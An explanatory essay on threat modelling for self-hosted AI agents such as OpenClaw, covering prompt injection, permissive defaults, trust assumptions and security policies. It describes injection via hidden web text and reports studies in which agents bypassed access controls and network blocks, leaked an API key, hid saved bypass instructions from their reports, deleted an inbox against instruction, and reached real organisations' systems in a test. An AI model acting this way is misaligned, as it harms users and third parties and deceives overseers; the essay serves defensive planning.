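# Threat modelling for self-hosted AI agents: from a configuration that works to one that is safe

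## What a self-hosted agent is and what a threat model is for

A self-hosted AI agent is a language model connected to tools and chat apps by software that a person or team, called the operator, runs on their own computer or server. The model itself often runs elsewhere, at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the operator's software sends it text over the internet. An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools, which are functions the model can call to run a command, read or change a file, open a web page or send a message. For example, an agent asked why last night's tests failed can check the log instead of just listing the usual causes, as a chatbot would.

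A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what the people responsible will do in response. Engineers write them for many kinds of systems, such as banking software and medical devices. A self-hosted agent needs one because text influences what it does, and much of that text comes from people other than its operator. An agent that handles every task its operator tries may still do serious damage when someone else supplies the text.

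### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw is the self-hosted agent with the fullest public documentation and the one researchers have studied most. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. He wrote in OpenClaw's naming announcement that it began as a relay for WhatsApp messages. Early users knew it as Clawdbot. Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, asked for a name change, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January, according to OpenClaw's history. Reports from that winter use all three names for the same program.

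It is hard to say how many people run OpenClaw. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August 2026. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so both measure interest better than use. The non-profit foundation behind OpenClaw has written of 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining a claw, so that figure can't be used as a user count either. Franzen (2026) observed in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public interest has dropped well below its March 2026 peak. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, is aimed at teams and adds shared sessions, roles and approval controls, whereas the original mainly served one person.

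Hermes Agent and NanoClaw are other agents of the same kind. Nous Research, a New York laboratory, launched Hermes Agent in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, Hermes Agent later overtook OpenClaw in daily text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. NanoClaw is newer, and Franzen traces it partly to worries about OpenClaw's security and isolation.

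### A team, a Slack workspace and an agent

In an invented example, a team of 12 people puts an agent into its company's Slack workspace. The workspace has 150 members: the team, 129 other staff and 9 guests from outside the company. The agent runs on a small server and can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, send messages and schedule jobs. It also holds a token with write access to a code repository and a read-only key to a cloud account. At first, anyone in the workspace may message it.

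Any of the agents above would fit this description. Where a detail depends on the software, OpenClaw supplies it here.

### The path of one message

A developer on the team asks the agent in Slack why last night's tests failed. Slack passes the message to the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the team's server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway on each host manages all the chat connections, whether to Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. The operator's control programs also connect to it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the gateway as a key trust boundary, meaning a line between parties that deserve different degrees of trust, because it controls which messages get in and which conversation they join.

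The gateway first checks the sender. Under the defaults described in OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels reply to a stranger's direct message with a pairing code and don't process the message. The operator must approve the pairing request before the stranger can talk to the agent. Group chats use an allowlist, and the agent usually responds there only when someone mentions it. The example team has lifted all these restrictions, so its gateway will accept the developer's question and would accept the same question from any of the other 149 members.

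Next the gateway attaches the message to a session, which is a continuing conversation with a transcript on disk. The runtime, the part of the software that deals with the model, then puts together the text the model will see. The developer's question makes up only a little of it. The rest comes from several places:

- Instruction files describe the agent's role and how it should behave. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, names AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and TOOLS.md.
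- The session transcript supplies what people and the agent have said so far.
- Memory holds facts and preferences from earlier conversations, often as notes that the agent itself wrote.
- Skills are folders of instructions for particular kinds of task, sometimes with scripts. Operators can write their own or install other people's from ClawHub, a public registry.
- Tool descriptions tell the model which functions it can call.

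The model reads all of this and returns a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the end of the test log. The gateway carries it out, and the settings determine where the command runs. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can touch, but its August 2026 comparison of itself with Hermes Agent lists sandboxing as off by default. On the team's server, the command would therefore run with the permissions of the gateway's account.

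The command's output goes back to the model as more text. The model may then call another tool, perhaps to fetch a web page about an error message in the log, and that result goes back to the model too. This loop continues until the model produces an ordinary answer, which the gateway posts in Slack. The transcript stays on disk. The agent may also save a note to memory, for example that the tests fail when the disk is full, and that note can appear in the model's input next week when somebody else asks about something else.

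The same loop can run without anyone sending a message. A scheduled job starts the agent at a set time with instructions written in advance, and OpenClaw also has a periodic "heartbeat" that can wake it. An operator can also pair a phone or a second computer with the gateway, which can give the agent commands to use that device's camera, record its screen or get its location. New devices need the operator's approval, though OpenClaw can automatically approve direct connections from the gateway's own machine.

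*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into seven components, while Jin and colleagues divide it into five. For a threat model, the exact number matters much less than the fact that text from many authors, some of it weeks old, ends up in one place, and that the model's response to it can become a command on a real machine.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct when a sender types it, as when one of the nine guests words a message so that the agent disregards a restriction in its instruction files. It is indirect when it is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or the output of a tool. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a web page whose hidden text tells it to disclose information from its context. If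 the agent complies, it is no longer acting for the person who asked for the summary.

Direct injection requires an attacker who can message the agent, and in the example 150 people can. An attacker can use indirect injection without an account in the workspace, as long as they control content that the agent is likely to read. Once the agent can fetch web pages, nobody can list everyone who might attack it this way.

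Some misuse involves no prompt injection. If the gateway accepts a guest as a sender, the guest can ask the agent to print a private file, and the agent may do it. A filter that looks for suspicious text would find little to flag in such a request.

A language model can't reliably ignore instructions that come from the wrong place, because it receives all its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's rules, the developer's question and the fetched web page all sit in that sequence. Software marks where each part begins, and models learn in training to give some parts more weight than others. But the marks are also tokens, and although the training works most of the time, nobody can list in advance the wordings that make it fail. Wang and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues in which text that imitated such marks blurred the line between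 a user's instructions and a tool's output.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a reliable fix. They send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. This fix isn't available for the language models in common use, because they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

Even with one, it would still be hard to define how outside text should influence the agent. A developer who asks the agent to build a project wants it to follow the build instructions in the project's README file, which comes from outside the conversation. An email saying that a meeting has moved to three o'clock should change what the agent does with the calendar. A rule that outside text must never influence the agent's actions would therefore make it useless for much of what people want from it, and any weaker rule requires a judgement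 about what the operator would have wanted. Models make that judgement well in ordinary cases, but attackers look for cases where they don't.

For these reasons, a careful operator assumes the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and enforces firm limits outside the model. Hermes Agent's security policy, as quoted by OpenClaw, takes a strict version of this position: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." OpenClaw's developers would also count policy checks in the gateway's code as a boundary, but not the model's own judgement.

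### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The questions suit a small team because they require no special notation or security department.

The answer to *What are we working on?* is a description of the system as it stands, including the people around it. Jin and colleagues argue that the severity of the risks depends on the deployment: whether one person or several use the agent, whether outsiders can reach it, whether it uses third-party skills, and whether it is connected to sensitive accounts. Nobody can therefore write a complete threat model for OpenClaw in general. The project's threat model for its platform is a useful start, but it can't include the example team's repository token or its nine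 guests.

*What can go wrong?* Jin and colleagues describe attackers by who they are, what they can do and what they want. An attacker may be a person in a chat channel, the author of a web page or document, the developer of a malicious skill, someone posing as a paired device, or another user of the same agent. The aims they list are to redirect the agent's work, extract private data, and cause destructive actions such as deleting files. They also repeat a distinction from earlier research between threats *to* the agent and threats *through* it. The second kind is probably more serious for the example team. Someone who uses the agent to change the company's code may have no interest in the agent itself. It helps to write each danger as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "a guest causes a change to the repository", because "prompt injection" names a method but doesn't specify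 the damage.

Several published frameworks help a team notice dangers it would otherwise miss. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft in the late 1990s, is a checklist of six kinds of threat to consider for each component: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiating an action, disclosing information, denying service and gaining extra privileges. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MAESTRO, which Huang applied to OpenClaw's code, divides the agent into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding market in plugins and skills, so that the analysis covers more than the model. The three overlap a good deal, and a team of 12 could get by with one of them or with an hour of careful discussion at a whiteboard.

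*What are we going to do about it?* For each event on the list, the team can make it impossible, make it less likely, limit the damage, or accept the risk in writing. Removing write access from the repository token would stop the agent from using that token to change the code, whatever anyone asks it to do. It would also prevent any useful work that involves committing code. Most of the choices involve a similar trade-off, and the maintainers face it on behalf of all users. According to GitHub's interview with them, tighter workspace restrictions brought complaints from users, while looser ones risked security incidents.

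To answer *Did we do a good job?*, the team has to check whether its description still matches the system and whether the controls work on the running agent. A description of OpenClaw goes out of date quickly. The project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, and that version alone contained roughly half of all the code contributions ever merged. Huang's analysis dates from February 2026 and points to individual source files, so a reader today would need to check each defence in it against the current code. OpenClaw's audit command catches some of the drift in an operator's settings. According to Huang, it flags a gateway that takes direct messages from anyone. The team itself has to decide whether the nine guests should be able to give orders to a program with write access to the company's code.

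## Why a configuration that works may not be safe

The example team's configuration works, meaning that the agent completes the tasks its operator tried, such as finding out why last night's tests failed. A configuration is safe if no sender or content that the threat model covers can bring about an outcome the operator has ruled out, such as a guest causing a change to the repository. The developer's successful request is good evidence that the configuration works, but almost no evidence that it is safe.

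### One case and every case

The first claim, that the agent works, is existential. It is true if things go well for at least one combination of sender, message and state of the agent's memory. The second claim, that no guest can change the repository, is universal. It has to hold for nine people, everything they could write, every page or file the agent might read for them, and every order in which all this could arrive. Order matters because the agent has a memory. With 150 possible senders, there are 22,500 ways to choose who sends the first message and who sends the second, even without considering what the messages contain.

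More testing gives only limited assurance. If the team tries 300 ordinary requests and all of them go well, an agent that fails on 1% of requests would still have had about a 5% chance of passing. The team therefore can't confidently rule out that failure rate, which would mean about one failure a day at 100 requests a day. The calculation also holds only if future requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker looks for requests that nobody tested.

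Some universal claims are nevertheless easy to establish. For example, a read-only repository token rules out code changes through that token for all 150 senders and every web page, and 300 successful tests can't guarantee that. The team would still have to look for other ways to change the code, such as a second credential on the server.

A safe configuration may also fail to work. An agent with no tools can't change the repository, but it can't read the test log either.

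### Errors in one direction only

Operators quickly notice when an agent has too little permission, because commands fail and users complain. Too much permission causes no errors, since every task succeeds just as it would under tighter settings.

The documentation reflects this difference. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* is a troubleshooting page for operators who have hit a refusal and want to know which setting to change. When the sandbox's policy blocks a tool, the first fix listed in an unofficial copy of the page is to turn the sandbox off. The second, narrower fix is to allow that one tool inside the sandbox. An operator in a hurry may well choose the first, which gets the agent working but leaves it running without a sandbox.

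Settings probably become looser over several months, because each refusal gives someone a reason to remove a restriction and nothing in daily use gives anyone a reason to restore it. OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance advises operators to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. This helps because failed tasks show operators what access is missing, whereas operators who start with too much have to go looking for the excess.

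Developers can sometimes turn a silent mismatch into an error. If an operator tells OpenClaw to run a command in the sandbox while the sandbox is off, the command fails. According to an older version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the command used to run silently on the gateway's machine instead. A test that printed a log file would then have succeeded without showing the operator where it ran.

### The defaults and how they have changed

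Three defaults matter most here. The current OpenClaw's *Exec tool* page covers commands and the sandbox, and OpenClaw's *Access control* covers sessions.

| Setting | Default | Documentation from | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the gateway's machine | Run without approval | October 2026 | Before April 2026, a command not on an approved list needed a person's approval |
| Sandbox | Off | October 2026 | Off |
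| Direct messages | All share one session | September 2026 | Same default, but in May 2026 the command-line setup gave each sender a separate session |

OpenClaw changed its default for command approval in version 2026.4.2, at the beginning of April. The release notes describe the new default as "YOLO mode", a common nickname for letting an agent act without asking. An operator who read the documentation in March would have expected unfamiliar commands to wait for approval. If they had never set the option, the upgrade presumably changed it, and the agent would have seemed to improve because it interrupted people less often.

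The session default has a similar history. Two teams that ran the same setup program and accepted all its suggestions, one in May and one in September, could have ended up with different separation between their senders. A threat model should therefore record the value in force and the software version, not just the word "default".

### Settings that don't do what they appear to do

Sometimes a restriction that the operator has set in the configuration file doesn't have the effect the operator expects. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* lists several examples that the project's audit command checks for.

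An operator can specify a container image, a memory limit and no network access for the sandbox but leave its mode at "off", in which case the other values have no effect. This is hard to notice because the setting that decides where commands run defaults to "auto", which uses the sandbox if one is active and the gateway's machine otherwise. The developer's question about the tests would get the same answer in both cases.

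OpenClaw's documents are confusing about whether tools run in a sandbox by default. The diagram in *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, still marked as a draft in November 2026, says tools run in a "Docker sandbox (default) or host (exec approvals)". But the May 2026 guidance calls sandboxing opt-in, and the October page on running commands has it off by default. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* suggests an explanation: Docker is the default among four kinds of sandbox, but the mode that turns sandboxing on defaults to "off". The words "exec approvals" are misleading too, because commands on the host run without approval unless the operator changes that. A team that copied the diagram into its own threat model would list two protections the agent may not have.

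Another mode, "non-main", puts every session in the sandbox except the agent's main one. Under the default session setting, all direct messages go to the main session, so a guest's direct message would run outside the sandbox even though conversations in shared channels would run inside it. An operator who wants every conversation in the sandbox has to choose the mode "all".

Deny lists cause a different misunderstanding. An operator can pair other devices with the gateway and deny them particular commands, but OpenClaw only matches deny-list entries against the exact names of its own commands, such as `system.run`. It does not check the text that `system.run` passes to the device's shell. If an operator adds the name of a program for deleting files, the entry has no effect, but the operator may reasonably believe it works because it appears in the configuration.

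Similarly, denying an agent the tools for writing and editing files doesn't necessarily make it read-only. If it can still run commands, it can use them to create, change or delete files wherever its account or sandbox permits. The operator may still think of the agent as read-only, and a test in which it declines to use its editing tool would appear to confirm this.

A restriction may also apply to fewer agents or conversations than the operator thinks. OpenClaw can run several agents on one gateway, and a setting for one agent can override a general one. If the team sets a "minimal" set of tools for everything and a colleague later gives the build agent a wider set, the general setting stays in the file but no longer applies to the build agent. An upgrade can cause a similar problem. OpenClaw's August 2026 release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe new permission levels for individual sessions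 and state that existing sessions without a level keep the earlier global policy. A team could try the new control in a new conversation and overlook the old conversation that everyone uses.

Empty lists can also mislead. OpenClaw's September documentation warns that an empty channel allowlist leaves chat commands that begin with a slash effectively open to that channel, whereas most people would read an empty list of permitted senders as permitting nobody.

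Shared sessions are an easy risk to miss because they are convenient for one person, who wants the agent to remember conversations from both a phone and a laptop. In the example team, the same default would put a developer's direct message about an unreleased product in the same conversation as a guest's question ten minutes later. Even without an attack, the agent could use the developer's message in its answer to the guest, and the developer would get no warning. The audit command recommends separate sessions when it detects direct messages from several people. Separate sessions provide only partial isolation, because the agent's tools can by default reach other conversations on the same gateway.

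### Why the defaults are permissive

OpenClaw's maintainers assume a single trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The reasoning has some force, because a person who runs an agent on their own computer could type the same commands themselves. They also want the agent to use the files and programs already there, many of which a sandbox would block. Approval prompts are a bigger problem for an agent that runs all day than for one that a person watches, since a job that needs an answer overnight will wait or fail.

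OpenClaw's maintainers describe its defaults overall as conservative, which is mostly fair for incoming connections. An ordinary installation accepts network connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels turn away strangers. These defaults limit who can give the agent instructions, but they do little to limit the commands it may run once it has accepted a message.

OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance warns that content isn't trustworthy just because the sender is trusted. Even if an agent has only one operator, that operator may ask it to read a stranger's web page. Under the default settings, the agent's next command then runs on the operator's machine without anyone seeing it first.

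According to Docker's *YOLO Mode*, several common coding agents run without approval only if the user turns that on, and Claude Code's option for it contains the word "dangerously". The comparison with OpenClaw isn't perfect, because a developer using a coding agent is usually at the keyboard and can answer a prompt. Still, a person who types that option knows they have removed a protection, while someone who accepts OpenClaw's defaults may not realise that the protection is missing.

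OpenClaw's maintainers also seem to have doubts about running without prompts. *Safer Than YOLO* calls this "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduces an optional mode in which a second model reviews unfamiliar commands and refers uncertain ones to a person. The maintainers considered making this mode the default later, but had not done so by October.

The permissive default is reasonable for an agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, where the worst outcome is an afternoon spent reinstalling. It is unsuitable for the example team, whose server holds a token that can change the company's code. A command can succeed in both deployments, so the software can't use that success to distinguish them.

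### What operators and developers have reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), a study from York University in Toronto, gives some idea of how often such problems come up in practice. The study began with more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models filtered the Reddit posts, leaving 1,218 that both classified as relevant. People then reviewed these posts and the GitHub issues, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern.

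The researchers matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses that MITRE maintains. They assigned 521 labels of 59 types, and sorted them into eight groups:

| Group | Labels | Share | Most frequent type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Improper access control |
| Exposure of information | 96 | 18.4% | Disclosure of sensitive information |
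| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Improper input validation |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Use of code from an untrusted source |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected credentials |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Server-side request forgery |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Uncontrolled use of resources |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Failure of a protection mechanism |

Server-side request forgery means getting a server to make network requests on an attacker's behalf.

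Access problems come first by a wide margin, including permissive defaults, weak authentication and agents acting beyond the limits people thought they had set. One Reddit user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and wrote that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The quotation doesn't show whether the software had a fault or the user had allowed more than they realised, but either way the agent could do something its operator believed it couldn't.

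The 35.3% is a share of labels and does not directly measure the proportion of installations with an access problem. Akhond and colleagues state that a label means the report contains evidence of a weakness, and that they did not confirm that anyone could exploit it. One report can have several labels, and several reports can concern the same flaw, so the 521 labels do not correspond to 521 separate flaws. The Reddit posts averaged about two labels each and the GitHub issues just over one, so each post counts for more in the totals, even though the posts usually contain less technical detail. People who write about security on Reddit are also not a random sample of operators.

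The study may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes, but the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the models rejected 20,000 posts, they could have missed about 300 relevant ones, more than the 162 in the final set.

Many problems probably never reached Reddit or GitHub, because people can only report what they notice, and excess permission often has no visible effect. This may partly explain the small number of monitoring problems, since an operator without logs is unlikely to discover what the logs would have shown.

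### Exposed gateways

A gateway is exposed to the internet when computers elsewhere can connect to it. An ordinary OpenClaw installation isn't exposed by default, but the project's container images listen for outside connections, and the maintainers tell operators to require authentication when they use them. According to the May 2026 guidance, Docker sends traffic for a container's published ports through its own forwarding rules, so a firewall that only blocks incoming traffic to the host may leave the gateway reachable.

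Internet scans look for such gateways by trying many addresses and recording which ones reply with a response characteristic of the software. Akhond and colleagues quote a Reddit post that mentions more than 900 exposed Clawdbot gateways and attributes leaked keys and chats to misconfiguration. The software's old name suggests that the figure dates from early 2026, and the quotation gives no scanning method, so the figure is a poor guide to the number exposed today.

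Even an accurate count of exposed gateways would not show how many had been compromised, because a reply shows only that a connection is possible. To take control, an attacker would also have to exploit missing or weak authentication or a flaw in the software. OpenClaw's gateway requires authentication by default and refuses connections if the operator hasn't configured any, so a scan could count a gateway that replies but rejects anyone who can't authenticate. Evidence of compromise has to come from elsewhere, such as an unfamiliar paired device, commands that nobody on the team requested, or a credential in use from an unknown address.

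Scans can also overcount and undercount. One gateway may appear under two addresses, and some apparent gateways are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Gateways on private networks don't appear, though people outside may still be able to instruct the agent. The example team's gateway can accept connections only from its own machine and still receive every Slack message, because it opens the connection to Slack itself. An internet scan would then miss it, but all nine guests could still ask it to run a command.

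## Stating the assumptions

An assumption in a threat model is a claim the team relies on without building a defence in case it is false. The example team might assume that nobody else can log in to its server. If a former contractor still has an account there, restrictions in Slack won't stop the contractor from editing the agent's settings. A written assumption is most useful when the team also records what would happen if it were false and a test that could show that it is.

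A threat model for a self-hosted agent has to cover at least eight matters:

- who the operator is
- which senders trust one another
- whether the host and the settings files are trustworthy
- how the chat service proves identity
- whether plugins count as trusted code
- what the team trusts the model to do
- what the model provider sees
- which outcomes the team rules out

OpenClaw's maintainers have published a position on most of these assumptions. A team can use it, but only after checking that its own deployment is the kind the maintainers had in mind.

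### The operator and the senders

OpenClaw's September 2026 trust model allows one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the permissions the operator has given it.

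In May, OpenClaw described a "personal assistant" model and recommended one user per machine, although it also accepted a company team sharing an agent used only for business. By September, the definition itself included a mutually trusting team. The September version also has named roles that limit what each teammate's connection to the gateway can do, but the maintainers call these collaboration guardrails and not isolation. In May, the tools for reading other conversations reached only an agent's own session and those it had started, but they now reach the whole gateway by default. OpenClaw therefore supports a larger group than before, with weaker separation between its members in at least this respect.

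A gateway often has more operators than the team thinks. OpenClaw's maintainers treat anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. The May guidance adds that the gateway's shared token gives full operator access through its web interface, even to a program that requests less. If the token is in a password manager that 40 people can open, the gateway has at least 40 potential operators. To test its assumption, the team can list the server accounts with write access, the paired devices and the people who can get the token, then compare that list with the operators it expected.

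For each person whose messages the gateway accepts, the team can ask whether it would give that person a login on the server. Anyone it would refuse can still get much of the same access through the agent.

Giving each sender a separate session doesn't give them separate permissions. The gateway uses a session key to decide which conversation a message belongs to, and OpenClaw's maintainers describe the key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". Conversations in separate sessions still use the same tools and credentials. An operator can show this by using two test accounts to ask the agent to read the same harmless file.

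### The host, the chat service and plugins

OpenClaw's maintainers assume that only trusted people can write to the gateway's files. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy excludes vulnerability reports that depend on such access, including access to the agent's memory files. The assumption is reasonable for people, but the agent can write files too. With the sandbox off, its commands run under the gateway's account, which normally owns the settings and memory files.

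In the May version, only the owner can use the agent's built-in configuration tool, and it can't change the command-approval settings. But these restrictions don't apply to ordinary shell commands, and Hermes Agent's security page describes the same gap in that software. The assumption that only operators can change the settings is therefore false if anyone else can get the agent to run unrestricted commands. The team can test this assumption by checking which account runs the commands and which owns the settings files. Keeping a copy of the settings on another machine would also let the team spot later changes.

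The gateway relies on Slack to identify the account that sent a message. If someone takes over a developer's Slack account, the gateway will treat that person as the developer. OpenClaw also has optional settings, for Slack and several other services, that recognise senders by name, and the May guidance lists these among its dangerous flags. People can usually change their display names, so an allowlist should contain account IDs. The team can check the list for names, then remove a test account from it and confirm that the agent stops answering that account.

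Even when the sender's identity is reliable, someone else may have written part of the text the model receives. By default, the May version passes quoted replies and thread history to the model even when their authors aren't on the allowlist. A setting can filter this text. The maintainers treat reports about such text as suggestions for hardening unless the reports show that someone got past a boundary.

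Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so if the team wrongly trusts a plugin's author, the plugin can use whatever the gateway can use, and a sandbox for the agent's commands won't contain it. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy, reading files and running commands on the host is expected behaviour for an installed plugin. A valid vulnerability report must show something more, such as a plugin that loads without authentication. OpenClaw scans plugins before installation and blocks critical findings by default, but a scan can miss things. A better test is a list of installed plugins with their exact versions and the name of the team member who read each one. The list should also cover skills, because under the May guidance operators should treat skill folders as trusted code.

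### What the team trusts the model to do

OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that it "can be manipulated". A threat model based on this advice treats the model as untrusted. The May guidance describes restrictions written into the model's instructions as soft guidance only.

Approval prompts let a person review a command before it runs, but the maintainers classify them as guardrails for the operator's intent, not as isolation. An approval covers the exact request and, where possible, one local file that the command names, but not everything an interpreter may load once it starts. A developer who approves a build script may therefore be approving code they haven't seen.

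An untrusted model can do damage without an attacker. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated seven kinds of error, including missing files, denied permissions and rate limits. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing graded as medium or high severity. Agents searched unrelated files, got round access controls and emailed strangers to ask for missing data. In 406 successful runs without errors, one behaviour was graded as medium severity and none as high.

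One agent lacked permission to read a file, found it had administrator rights, and printed secrets that included the researchers' OpenAI key. Another got round a network block and saved instructions for doing so in its memory, where later sessions could find them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. Overall, the agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports. Even when such an action succeeded, they omitted it 41% of the time.

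The 64.9% applies to runs in which the researchers deliberately caused an error, so it isn't the failure rate for everyday work. They tested five systems, including Claw Code, but not OpenClaw, which is a different program. Most runs used GPT-5, which is no longer current. A language model did most of the grading. A second model graded 150 of the runs with unsafe behaviour and agreed with the first 82% of the time on whether there was any. The exact figure is uncertain, but even a much lower one would matter to a team whose agent regularly runs into missing files and expired passwords. Newer models may not fix the problem, since five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable.

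An earlier instruction may not prevent such accidents either. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox after the user had told it not to delete any emails. The paper attributes this to context compression: the conversation had grown too long for the model, so the software shortened it and removed the instruction.

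To test this assumption, the team can ask, for each outcome it wants to prevent, what would stop the agent if the model tried to cause it. If the only answer is that the model wouldn't try, the team is relying on the model to prevent that outcome. The team can also run a copy of the agent without real credentials on a task that involves a missing file, then check the command log, which is better evidence of what the agent did than its own account.

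### What the model provider sees

An agent running on the team's own server still sends the model's entire input to the provider unless the model also runs on the team's hardware. A team that overlooks this could break a confidentiality agreement the first time the agent opens a customer's file.

The provider may also act on what it receives. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their study, an agent using GPT-5.2 failed to find a text file on a researcher's website. It then read every text file in that researcher's GitHub repositories, including one that contained a well-known AI safety test with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account and notified its billing contact, although nobody had asked the agent about weapons. The university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. A company that relied on such an account would also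 have lost its agent.

The team can record one complete request to the provider and read it, then check the provider's terms on storage and monitoring. Running a model locally would remove the provider from the list. But according to the May guidance, smaller models are more susceptible to prompt injection, and a small team may not have the hardware for a large one.

### The reports OpenClaw closes without action

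The team must also decide which outcomes it will not accept. Unlike the other assumptions, this list is a choice, so it can't be false, but it may be vague or incomplete. The team can test each entry by asking whether someone with the logs could tell that the outcome had happened.

OpenClaw's maintainers don't supply such a list. They publish a list of findings that they normally close without action, which answers the different question of what counts as a flaw in their software. The September version includes:

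- prompt injection that doesn't also bypass a policy, authentication or the sandbox
- attacks between hostile users who share a gateway
- complaints that a session key fails to authorise each user
- the default that lets agents read other sessions on the gateway
- missing web protections on a gateway that only its own machine can reach

The entry on reading other sessions is new since May, in line with the wider default. Copies of OpenClaw's security policy also differ on prompt injection. One excludes "prompt injection attacks" altogether, while the copy that mentions memory files excludes them only when they cross no other boundary.

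The rule follows from the maintainers' view of the model. They write that prompt injection is not solved and that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They already assume that the model can be misled, so a report that somebody misled it gives them no specific code to fix, while a report that injected text escaped the sandbox identifies a fault. The project also has no budget for paid reports, so the rule presumably saves the maintainers a lot of reading.

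The obvious criticism is that the user suffers the same harm whether or not the tools involved worked as designed. Ying and colleagues and Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* both describe injected web text that makes the agent leak private data through its ordinary tools.

The rule is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch to OpenClaw could make the model immune to injected text. It is harder to defend as a way to divide responsibility, because the default settings leave the sandbox off and let commands run without approval. Injected text then often has no boundary to cross before it does damage, so the least protected installations also produce the fewest valid reports. Ying and colleagues overstate the point when they describe OpenClaw as running without sandbox isolation, because an operator can turn the sandbox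 on. Once it is on, the maintainers will accept a report of an escape from it.

The rule makes the operator responsible for setting boundaries, watching for harm that doesn't cross any of them, and dealing with the consequences. The maintainers don't regard such harm as a vulnerability, so the operator shouldn't wait for a security notice about it.

### Hermes Agent's security statement

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, in a copy from July 2026, takes much the same position. It describes Hermes Agent as a single-tenant personal agent, treats everyone on an allowlist as equally trusted, and regards session identifiers as routing handles. Prompt injection by itself is out of scope, though the developers welcome suggestions for better filters if they are filed as ordinary issues.

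Under the policy, only the operating system counts as a boundary, so Nous Research classes approval prompts and tool allowlists as heuristics. If the agent reads the open web, incoming email or channels with several users, the supported arrangement is to sandbox the whole agent. Sandboxing only shell commands would leave plugins, skills and a separate code-running tool outside the sandbox. The default runs commands directly on the host, so an operator who keeps it and lets the agent read such content is outside the supported arrangement. OpenClaw's documents contain no rule as blunt as this.

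The two projects also differ on missing allowlists. Nous Research treats it as a bug if Hermes Agent accepts requests from the network before the operator has set one. Hermes Agent's security page says the software asks for approval of commands it recognises as dangerous, and a second model decides the clearer cases. That is more cautious than OpenClaw's default of running commands without asking. However, the page loosely calls command approval one of the agent's security boundaries, which the policy says it is not.

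Nous Research's guide for work machines confirms that running commands on the host provides no isolation. If the example team switched to Hermes Agent, accepted everyone in the workspace and kept that setting, its main assumptions would still be false.

### A test environment that was online

A team may also assume that the agent is isolated from the internet or the company's network. Anthropic made this mistake when testing its own models in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

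Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the connection. Models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, and one published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

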